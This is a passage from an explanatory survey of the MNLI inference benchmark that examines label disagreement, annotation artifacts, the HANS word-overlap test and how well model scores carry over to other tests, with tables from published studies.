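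ChaosNLI provides more direct evidence that matching the gold labels is different from agreeing with readers. Nie and colleagues had a second group of 100 people label 200 of the MNLI pairs, and the group's majority matched the old gold label on 66% of them. RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI, matched the gold label on 67% of all 1,599 pairs, so by the usual measure it did as well as the 100 people. But the second group matched the first group's majority on 86% of pairs, while RoBERTa matched the first group's majority on only 64%. RoBERTa did better on the SNLI pairs, matching the first group's majority on 79%, but the second group matched it on 94%.

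A program that passes the human score on MNLI may therefore draw better inferences than the crowdworkers did, or it may be better at predicting one panel's votes. The score alone can't show which is true. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) similarly finds no real evidence that models had surpassed people on the benchmarks of its time, and adds that the comparisons were too flawed to show that people were still ahead either.

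### Remedies and their costs

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, and later Nie and colleagues, recommend scoring models against the whole distribution of human labels. If 60 of 100 people choose entailment and 40 choose neutral, the ideal model gives those labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Nie and colleagues compared distributions using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. On the MNLI pairs, the distributions from two groups of 100 people were 0.07 apart. The nine models they tested were between 0.31 and 0.32 from the human distribution, slightly worse than giving every label a probability of one third. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models have since come closer but remain well short of people.

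This remedy needs many labels per item. Nie and colleagues paid up to about 5 cents a label, or $5 for an item with 100 labels. At that price, relabelling MNLI's test items would cost about $98,000, and relabelling its training items nearly $2 million. Language models could supply cheaper labels, but *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research showing that their answers only partly reproduce human patterns of disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text labelling in general, 13 models' average agreement with a human annotator fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. A distribution also includes careless votes along with considered ones, and it doesn't show why people disagreed.

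Allowing several correct labels per item, as AmbiEnt does, keeps the alternative readings and can leave out the mistakes, but it takes skilled work. The four VariErr annotators each spent about 41 hours on 500 pairs, or roughly 20 minutes per pair between them. At that rate, MNLI's test items would take more than 6,000 hours. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the VariErr data to separate an item's difficulty from lasting differences between annotators, which is possible only because the same people judged the pairs twice.

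Someone must also decide how many votes a label needs to count as correct. When Jiang and de Marneffe turned 100 votes into a set of labels, they required 20 votes, so a label with 19 counted as wrong. Predicting a set of labels is also harder for models than predicting a single label. The best model that Liu and colleagues trained gave exactly the right set for 43.6% of AmbiEnt pairs.

The easiest remedy is to remove contested items. MNLI already does this for the 1.8% without a majority, and a stricter rule could keep only unanimous pairs. That would discard about 42% of the checked pairs, and five votes are a poor basis for choosing them. With five votes per pair, the rule would discard 41% of the fairly clear pairs on which 90% of readers agree, and keep about 9% of the pairs that split readers 60/40. The remaining test would be easier and would leave out much of what makes ordinary language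 hard to interpret.

A better use of the same information is to keep every item and report separate scores for pairs with high and low agreement. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) does this for models that process images as well as text. Doing it for MNLI would take almost no extra work, because Williams and colleagues published all five labels for every development item.

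## Clues in the hypotheses that annotators wrote

MNLI's annotators wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label. If they worded contradictions differently from entailments, a program can predict the label better than chance from the hypothesis alone, without comparing it with the premise.

### Three sentences for every premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that SNLI and MNLI annotators relied on a few habits to write three hypotheses quickly for each premise. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis, that at least three people are on the dock, makes the scene more general. The neutral hypothesis, that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, adds a purpose. The contradictory hypothesis, that she is not taking money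 for any of her sticks, uses negation.

SNLI's annotators often changed "dog" to "animal" or "guitar" to "instrument" to write an entailed hypothesis. For neutral hypotheses they added reasons, or adjectives such as "tall" and "sad". For contradictions they wrote "nobody", or said the people in the scene were asleep, which rules out most other activities. Each of these answers is sensible, but their repetition gives clues to the label. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of them, because the sample answers for a premise about two dogs included "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

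The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. In SNLI, 60% of entailment hypotheses have seven words or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis has nine. The differences are smaller in MNLI. In a sample of 8,500 MNLI training pairs, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues found that hypotheses averaged 11.4 words for entailment, 12.5 for neutral and 11.0 for contradiction (*New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, 2020).

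To find the most revealing words, both teams used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they had nothing to do with each other:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

A PMI of 0 means that the word carries no information about the label, and a positive value means that the word favours it. In the MNLI sample, the highest value belongs to "no":

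| Word | Label | PMI | Occurrences with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | contradiction | 0.931 | 407 of 461 |

About 88% of the occurrences of "no" are in contradictions, compared with about 33% expected by chance. That is 2.65 times as many, and the natural logarithm of 2.65 is 0.97. The published value is slightly lower because the researchers smoothed the counts, which stops rare words from getting extreme scores.

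Although "no" is a strong clue, it occurs in at most about 5% of the hypotheses, so a program would need many such clues to do well from wording alone.

### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier, fastText, on hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. fastText uses single words and short sequences, and ignores most of the sentence structure. It chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI items, against a majority-class baseline of 34.3%, and for 53.9% of matched MNLI items, against 35.4%. Its accuracy on mismatched MNLI was nearly as high, at 52.3%, so the annotators' habits do not depend much on the kind of text they were reading.

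*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets with a small neural network. The accuracies below are on test items, except those for MNLI, which are on the matched development set.

| How people made the dataset | Dataset | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators wrote hypotheses for a given label | SNLI | 69.0 | 34.3 |
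| | MNLI | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| Annotators labelled ready-made pairs | SciTail | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| | JOCI | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| | ADD-1 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| | SICK | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| | MPE | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Researchers recast another dataset | SPR | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| | FN+ | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| | DPR | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The network beat the majority class on six of the ten. SNLI showed by far the largest gain, as one would expect if the clues come from annotators writing hypotheses on request. But MNLI's gain of 20 points is no larger than that of SPR, whose hypotheses came from templates. Some SPR hypotheses, for example, say that a participant in an event was sentient. "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false whatever the premise is, so the network could succeed with ordinary knowledge about experts and campaigns. In FN+, an automatic procedure had replaced words with supposed paraphrases,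 and the ungrammatical results were mostly labelled "not entailed". A hypothesis-only score shows that the hypotheses contain information about the labels, but finding out what kind requires reading them.

RTE's hypotheses alone seem not to help predict the label, as MNLI's do. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained a simple hypothesis-only classifier on each dataset and got 54.3% on MNLI but 47.7% on RTE, which is below chance. But RTE's 2,490 training items may be too few for such a classifier to learn much.

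### How many items the clues settle

Gururangan and colleagues write that more than half of MNLI can be classified correctly using artifacts. This overstates the problem, because guessing alone gets about a third of the items right. Suppose that clues settle a share s of the items and that the classifier guesses the rest at the majority-class rate. Then:

s + (1 − s) × 0.354 = 0.539, so s = 0.185 / 0.646 ≈ 0.29

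On this reckoning clues settle about 29% of matched MNLI. The same sum gives 50% for SNLI.

A better classifier finds more clues. Bowman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses of the whole MNLI training set, and it reached 62.0% accuracy, which corresponds to about 41% of items. Clues also rarely determine the label with certainty, since even "no" points to the wrong label 12% of the time. A classifier with a 54% chance of being right on every item would get the same score as one that was always right on 29% of items and guessed the rest.

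Subtracting these figures from a model's score would be a mistake, because an item that a program can solve from the hypothesis may be just as solvable by reading both sentences. A score of 90% on MNLI therefore doesn't show how much a model relied on clues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) comes close to this mistake. It reports that a small model scored 61.6% on SNLI from hypotheses alone and 89.4% with the premises, and argues that any performance between 33.3% and 61.6% likely relies on spurious correlations. A model that scores below 61.6% has given no evidence of using the premise, but a model at 89.4% didn't necessarily get 61.6 of those points from the hypotheses alone. Poliak and colleagues more safely recommend reporting the hypothesis-only score as the baseline to beat. For MNLI, that raises the baseline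 from 35% to between 54% and 62%.

### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two to see whether models trained on full sentence pairs benefit from the clues. They called an item easy if their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled it correctly and hard otherwise. Of the three models they trained and tested on full pairs, DIIN did best, scoring 77.0% on the whole matched MNLI test set, 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on these clues.

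The gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the hard items are the ones that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Items with wrong or disputed labels are especially likely to be among them. Suppose that 10% of MNLI's labels were arbitrary. The classifier would get about two thirds of those items wrong, so they would make up 14% of the hard set and only 6% of the easy set. A model that labelled all the other items perfectly, without using any clues, would score about 96% on the easy set and 90% on the hard set.

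This effect is too small to explain DIIN's 23.5-point gap. Another part of the gap may exist because the easy items are also easy for someone who reads both sentences. For example, if the premise describes a man juggling, "The man is asleep" is an obvious contradiction.

DIIN's score on the hard items also counts in its favour. It got nearly two thirds of them right, while a model that repeated the hypothesis-only classifier's answers would get them all wrong.

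The gap has shrunk as models have improved. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested OLMo 3 32B, an openly available language model, without fine-tuning it on MNLI, and it scored 93.6% on easy items and 87.4% on hard ones. In the example above, arbitrary labels alone could produce a gap of about the same six points.

*HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) defines easy and hard items differently, using words and short phrases that go with one label more than 70% of the time in MNLI's training hypotheses. For example, "there are no" goes with contradiction 92% of the time, and "the most popular" goes with neutral 79% of the time. An item is easy if every such phrase in it points to the right label, and hard if every one points to the wrong label. Only about 15% of the mismatched development items fall into either group. On these, an older model called InferSent scored 92.7% on easy items and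 54.4% on hard ones, BERT scored 95.2% and 75.0%, and RoBERTa scored 96.5% and 81.4%. This hard set, too, probably has more than its share of mislabelled items, but every model was tested on the same items, so mislabelling can't explain why the gap fell from 38 points with InferSent to 15 with RoBERTa.

### Whether models use the clues

Gururangan and colleagues stress that an artifact does not make a label wrong, and that the problem is that the dataset contains too many items of certain kinds. If the premise describes a dog outdoors, a model that has learned that dogs are animals will label "There is an animal outdoors" correctly for a good reason. Discarding such items would remove real inferences along with the clues.

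Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) reply more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose SNLI items that a simple model could label, in most cases probably from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise to change the correct label without changing the hypothesis. In one item, the original premise had a little girl walking an ox through a lush green field, and the hypothesis was that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the new premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give both versions the same label.

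They tested a RoBERTa model that they had trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, with 50 rewritten items for each change of label:

| Original label | New label | Accuracy on the rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |

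The model plainly used the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but in the last row the model failed more than half the time to recognise that the new premise entailed a hypothesis annotators had written to be neutral. Its accuracy averages 73% over all six rows, compared with 91% on the normal test set. Some of that drop may come from the rewritten premises being harder, and some probably comes from the clues.

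*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated this kind of test on more tasks and datasets and found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful hypothesis-only baseline shows that a clue exists, but not that models use it.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted parts of the text to look for signs that current language models use these clues. Without any nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on MNLI's easy items than on its hard ones. Without the premise, it lost 18.1 points less. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", "no" and "never", the model lost more on easy items than on hard ones, as expected if those words had been giving away the answer. Two other open models behaved the same way, but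 the commercially hosted models mostly did not. These tests show what a model relies on when much of the text is missing, and it may not need the clues when both sentences are intact.

### Collecting hypotheses differently

If the clues come from the way people write, a different writing task might prevent them. Bowman and colleagues had professional annotators produce 8,500 training pairs under each of five procedures. One copied MNLI's procedure, and another gave annotators a whole paragraph as the premise. In two more, annotators edited existing text, which was a copy of the premise in one and a similar sentence from Wikipedia in the other. Editing was meant to save typing and keep the three hypotheses alike.

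They then trained RoBERTa on each dataset, with and without the premises. Finally, they trained the model further on the eight SuperGLUE tasks to check whether the new data was useful preparation for other tasks.

| Procedure | Hypothesis only | Both sentences | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI's | 57.9 | 84.8 | 72.2 |
| Paragraph as premise | 48.3 | 78.3 | 70.3 |
| Edit a copy of the premise | 40.4 | 82.9 | 69.6 |
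| Edit a similar sentence | 45.1 | 82.5 | 70.3 |

Editing the premise removed most of the advantage that the hypotheses alone had given, while accuracy with both sentences hardly fell. The strong link between negation and contradiction also largely disappeared. The validation sets may have had as few as 300 items each, which would give a margin of error of nearly six points, but hypothesis-only accuracy fell by much more than that, from 57.9% to 40.4%.

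In the fifth procedure, annotators wrote one sentence that was true of a premise but not of a similar one, and another that was false of the first premise only. This produced no neutral pairs, so only two labels were used. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 56.9%, compared with 62.4% for an equally large two-label sample of MNLI.

However, data from all four new procedures prepared models for other tasks less well than data from MNLI's procedure. The new data still helped, raising the SuperGLUE average above the 67.3 reached without any preparation. Bowman and colleagues call their main results conclusively negative. They suspect that an open-ended prompt leads people to write more creatively, which is good for training, and that the clues are a tolerable side effect. They add that the new procedures may still be useful for evaluation data, which is the relevant point for a benchmark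 like MNLI because test data doesn't have to be good for training.

Even a hypothesis-only score at chance would not prove that a dataset is free of clues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this with an artificial example, in which each premise contains one added code word and each hypothesis another. Neither word alone predicts the label, but the two together always do. A classifier given only the hypothesis cannot use its code word to beat chance, while a model given both sentences can get a perfect score from the code words alone.

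### Training models to disregard the clues

MNLI's hypotheses are already written, so other researchers have tried to change what models learn from them. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) weighted each training item by roughly 1 / P(label | hypothesis), so that the model learns most from items whose hypotheses have misleading wording. An item gets a weight of about 1.1 if the hypothesis alone makes the right label 90% probable, and a weight of 10 if it makes the right label only 10% probable.

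With one setting of this method, DIIN's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 48.8% on JOCI, a dataset on which MNLI's clues are misleading, and by 1.6 points on SICK. Its accuracy on matched MNLI fell from 76.2% to 71.5%. The gap between easy and hard items narrowed only because accuracy on the easy ones fell from 84.9% to 76.3%, while accuracy on the hard ones stayed at 66%. A smaller gap therefore doesn't by itself show that a model reasons better.

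In *HypoNLI*, Liu and colleagues instead deleted training items that contained revealing phrases. With a fairly strict threshold, InferSent's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 59.7% on their hard MNLI items, which the method was meant to help with, but fell from 70.4% to 67.5% overall.

Gururangan and colleagues pointed out a drawback of deletion. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that a pair is not a contradiction. They suggested balancing such words across the labels instead.

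### Hypotheses written by language models

Researchers now often use language models to write test items, but the text these models write has its own recurring patterns. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions and a third of its training premises to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. BERT classifiers that they trained on the resulting hypotheses alone scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on the human-written originals. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and "swimming" appears in roughly a third of the contradictions it wrote.

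The comparison is a little unfair to the models. SNLI's annotators were advised not to keep reusing the same sentence, whereas each model handled every premise separately, without access to what it had written before. Proebsting and Poliak also used only one prompt.

A better prompt can reduce these clues. In a 2026 study, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two newer models write hypotheses for recent Wikipedia sentences, either in MNLI's style or under instructions that ruled out the best-known clues. Volunteers checked the labels. A classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses got 65.5% of the MNLI-style items right, more than it does on MNLI itself, but only 41.9% of the others. Eight large language models, given both sentences, correctly labelled between 93% and 98% of the items written without the usual clues. These items were unusually clear, since the researchers kept only those on which every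 volunteer had agreed with the intended label. Still, current models can evidently draw such inferences without clues from the wording.

Newer benchmarks often include a hypothesis-only test, but it isn't always convincing. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that models do much worse without the premise and concludes that its data has no such artifacts. By that standard, SNLI would have no artifacts either, since RoBERTa's accuracy there falls from 91% to 70% without the premise. The relevant comparison is with always guessing the most common label. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, does compare its results with chance. Two language models given only the hypotheses had F1 scores, which penalize both missed items and false alarms, between 21 and 29, while random guessing would get 33. But a model that gives nearly the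 same answer every time can also get a low F1 score, even if the hypotheses are full of clues. Training a classifier on the benchmark's own hypotheses, as in the 2018 studies, would be a stricter check.

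## Whether MNLI scores carry over to other tests

If a high MNLI score means a model recognises entailment, the model should also do well on sentence pairs from outside MNLI. The best-known test of this targets a shortcut that, unlike clues in the annotators' wording, requires comparing the two sentences.

### Word overlap and HANS

"The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by noticing that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the second method still gives "entailment", which is wrong.

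McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set on which such shortcuts fail. It covers three rules that a model might have learned:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced".
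- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept".

Each rule is a special case of the one above it. The researchers counted the MNLI training pairs that fit each rule and those that contradict it, then tested a BERT model they had fine-tuned on MNLI.

| Rule | MNLI pairs that fit | MNLI pairs that contradict | BERT on HANS, rule gives right answer | BERT on HANS, rule gives wrong answer |
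|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MNLI but averaged about 55% on HANS, where guessing would get 50%. It labelled every pair like "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators" as entailment, although the first sentence does not entail the second. Three older models did even worse on most of the pairs where shortcuts such as word overlap give the wrong answer.

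MNLI accuracy didn't reveal this because MNLI has few examples that would expose it. When an MNLI hypothesis consists entirely of words from the premise, the correct label is "entailment" 89% of the time. The 261 exceptions make up less than 0.07% of the training set. If they are as rare in the test set, a model that gets all of them wrong loses less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. In about half of the exceptions, only the premise contains a negation, as in "I don't care" → "I care", so a model could label them correctly with a rule about negation and still ignore word order.

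HANS has 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 sentence templates, half of which produce entailments. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model can't reject a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". They used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because they often couldn't decide between neutral and contradiction. For instance, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge.

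Some of the sentences are hard for people. Three linguists averaged 97%, but crowdworkers averaged only 76%, even after the researchers discarded the 105 of 200 participants who missed at least one of ten simple control items. The crowdworkers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so they were not relying on word overlap.

BERT's failure on HANS means that its MNLI score overstated its ability to recognise entailment, but not that MNLI's labels are ill defined. People who disagree about background knowledge or implicature still agree that "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Even with a precise definition of entailment, MNLI could have contained too few pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails.

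### Extra training and larger models

BERT could arguably handle sentences like those in HANS if its training data required it to. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to MNLI's training data, and BERT's accuracy on all six parts of HANS rose to about 100%. Its MNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

To test whether BERT had only learned the templates, the researchers also left some of them out of the extra training. BERT got every subject-object swap right without having trained on any, but it got every entailed passive wrong, probably because the only passives in the extra data were non-entailments. On a separate set of short comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, the extra training raised accuracy on non-entailments from 28% to 73%, but on longer comparisons it raised accuracy only from 26% to 33%.

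Chance differences in training can also greatly affect a model's accuracy on other tests. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training items and the random starting values of the added classifier. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's matched development set, but their accuracy on subject-object swaps in HANS ranged from 0% to 66%. MNLI scores would therefore have been almost no help in choosing the copies that could tell a subject from an object.

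Larger models usually do better, as Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, found when they fine-tuned models of different sizes on MNLI:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 67.4 | 50.0 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 77.7 |
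| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.0 | 82.1 |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, MNLI accuracy rises by nearly 13 points while HANS accuracy stays close to chance. Above that size, HANS accuracy rises much faster than MNLI accuracy. Factors other than size also matter, since RoBERTa-base matches a BERT model nearly three times as large.

HANS scores also depend on the training software. With a different training program, BERT-base got almost the same MNLI score, 83.7%, but only 54.0% on HANS. Longer fine-tuning raised HANS accuracy. Bhargava and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the few HANS-like pairs in MNLI, which models take longer to learn. Two methods meant to keep models from learning superficial patterns left HANS accuracy near 50% and lowered MNLI accuracy.

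BERT-base still has this weakness after standard training. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS. Its method, which finds shortcuts and trains the model to rely on them less, raises the HANS score to 63.8% but lowers the MNLI score by about one point. Replacing the sentences with diagrams of their meaning doesn't solve the problem either. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), models trained on such diagrams predicted entailment even more often than models trained on text, possibly because the two diagrams in a pair also share many elements.

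A model can also fail HANS without being fine-tuned on MNLI. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a small general-purpose language model, scored 52.3% when given a few worked examples. Strengthening the parts of the network that track certain grammatical links raised the score to 54.9%. MNLI's lack of counterexamples can't fully explain the failure of a model like this, which may not follow the grammar well enough.

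### GLUE's own diagnostic set

Wang and colleagues expected problems of this kind and included the diagnostic set in GLUE to find them. They took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers and edited each one slightly to make pairs that share most of their words. They labelled every pair in both directions. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" doesn't entail "I have never seen a hummingbird", but the second sentence entails the first. A model that relies on word overlap would predict entailment in both directions.

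The team also checked the set for clues in the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI got 32.7% and 36.4% of the items right, which is close to chance.

The set's correlation measure, R₃, allows for the fact that the three labels are not equally common. If a is the accuracy, pₖ the share of the program's answers that have label k, and tₖ the share of gold labels that are k, then:

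R₃ = (a − Σ pₖtₖ) / √[(1 − Σ pₖ²)(1 − Σ tₖ²)]

The sum Σ pₖtₖ is the accuracy a program would get by giving its answers in random order. The gold labels are 42% entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction. For a program that uses the labels in those proportions, the formula simplifies to (a − 0.352) / 0.648.

The best 2018 system scored 28 on a scale that multiplies R₃ by 100. Six language-processing researchers who labelled 100 of the items averaged 80. Under the simplified formula, these scores correspond to accuracies of about 53% and 87%. The system's accuracy on MNLI was about 77%, so much of its success there did not carry over to these items.

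The system's scores varied widely by tag. It scored 85 on sentences with words like "all", 42 on double negation, and −3 on sentences in which a more general word makes a stronger claim. For example, someone who has set a meeting time has also considered it. "Not" reverses the inference, so a time that has not been considered has not been set, but a time that has not been set may still have been considered. Wang and colleagues found that their models treated deleted words and more general words as signs of entailment even in sentences like these.

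*GLUE: A Multi-Task Benchmark and Analysis Platform for Natural Language Understanding* advises against using its diagnostic set as a benchmark or comparing scores across categories, because the examples were picked by hand and the categories may differ in difficulty. The set can still show that one model handles negation better than another.

### Test items altered by a program

Hand-built sets are small, so some researchers use programs to alter existing items. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 methods to items from five GLUE tasks, including MNLI, QNLI and RTE. The methods included adding spelling mistakes, swapping in synonyms and appending irrelevant phrases. The average score of ELECTRA, a leading model at the time, fell from 93.2 to 41.7.

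Part of that drop comes from how the researchers selected the items. They kept an automatically altered item only if it fooled versions of both BERT and RoBERTa, so similar models were bound to do badly. The drop shows that different models share such errors, but not how often the errors would occur in ordinary text.

The researchers also found that about 90% of the automatically altered items either changed in meaning or also misled human annotators. They removed these items. If they had not, many of a model's apparent errors would have been errors in the labels. A low score on a new test therefore counts against a model only if the test's labels are correct, as they clearly are for most of HANS.

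### Splitting a hypothesis into small claims

Another approach needs no new gold labels, because it only checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) splits hypotheses into "atoms" that each state a single fact. In one pair, the premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". The hypothesis's atoms include that there are two people, that they are men, and that they cut the grass by hand.

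A model first labels the whole pair and then labels the premise with each atom. The researchers counted its answers as consistent if they followed three rules:

- If the premise entails the hypothesis, it entails every atom.
- If the premise contradicts the hypothesis, it contradicts at least one atom.
- If the pair is neutral, at least one atom is neutral and the premise contradicts none of them.

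They applied these rules only to atoms that the model itself said followed from the hypothesis. Six language models from 2023 and 2024 labelled 1,000 SNLI test items:

| Model | Accuracy on whole pairs | Consistent answers | Consistent when the whole pair was right | Consistent when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 87.9 | 89.6 | 74.8 |
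| Llama 3 70B | 87.7 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2 | 81.2 | 88.2 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2 | 80.9 | 85.9 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 46.9 |

GPT-4o mini was the most accurate, but GPT-4o was more consistent. Even on pairs that the models labelled correctly, 10% to 20% of their answers broke a rule. Some of these right answers may have been lucky or come from a cue in the full sentence that disappeared when the researchers split it.

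However, the rule for contradictions is too strict. Suppose the premise is "Only one of the two sisters is asleep" and the hypothesis is "The older sister and the younger sister are asleep". The premise rules out the hypothesis, but either sister could be the one who is asleep, so both atoms are neutral. A model that labels the hypothesis and both atoms correctly would break the rule. Such cases are probably rare among photo captions.

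Splitting also makes it less clear who a sentence is about. "There are two people who are men" contradicts the premise about the father and daughter only if it refers to the same two people. This ambiguity could explain some of GPT-4o's inconsistency, which was greatest when it had labelled the whole pair a contradiction. The percentages are therefore better for comparing models than for measuring how often a model contradicts itself.

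### What large language models can do

Developers of large language models rarely report NLI scores, so Madaan and colleagues tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families in 2024. None had been fine-tuned on MNLI or trained to follow instructions. The models did poorly on most benchmarks without worked examples and much better with even one, but using more than about ten helped little. The best models scored 80% to 90% on some benchmarks, with MNLI among the highest. No model exceeded 70% on the hardest part of Adversarial NLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool models.

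The researchers then read 40 MNLI pairs that the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, had apparently got wrong, and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one pair, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis is "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best". MNLI's gold label is neutral, but Llama chose entailment, as did 66 of the 100 people who labelled the pair for ChaosNLI. All 100 copies of BERT in the 2019 experiment had also disagreed with the gold label.

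All the examples that Madaan and colleagues print come from ChaosNLI, which contains only pairs with close votes. If all 40 of their examples do, their ambiguity is unsurprising. The researchers also knew the model's answers, which may have made those answers easier to defend.

Scores on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI support their reading. Llama 3.1 405B matched the original gold label on 64.0% of pairs and the majority of the 100 new annotators on 69.7%. The fine-tuned RoBERTa matched the original label more often (67%) than the new majority (64%), probably because it had learned some of the original annotators' habits.

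The largest Llama model was also almost always right when the 100 annotators mostly agreed, and less often as their votes became more divided. The pattern was weaker for the smallest Llama model, which made more mistakes on clear pairs. The errors HANS exposed were on clear pairs and are failures of the model, but errors that occur mainly where readers disagree come at least partly from giving each pair a single gold label.

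Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested newer models in November 2026, again without fine-tuning them. The table compares these models with RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on each task. The last column covers the 168 MNLI-style items that the researchers made from Wikipedia text that didn't exist before September 2026.

| Model | MNLI | RTE | Adversarial NLI | New MNLI-style items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 70.8 | – | – |
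| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 91.3 | 75.2 | 100.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 87.0 | 51.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 80.1 | 71.4 | 98.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 85.6 | 63.6 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 88.5 | 57.7 | 99.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 88.8 | 77.9 | 98.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 80.9 | 55.6 | 98.8 |

Current models can recognise entailment in ordinary sentences. None of the eight made more than three mistakes on the 168 new items, although these items are easier than MNLI's. The last column also corrects six models' scores for a tendency to favour one label, but Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 scored 98.2% without any correction.

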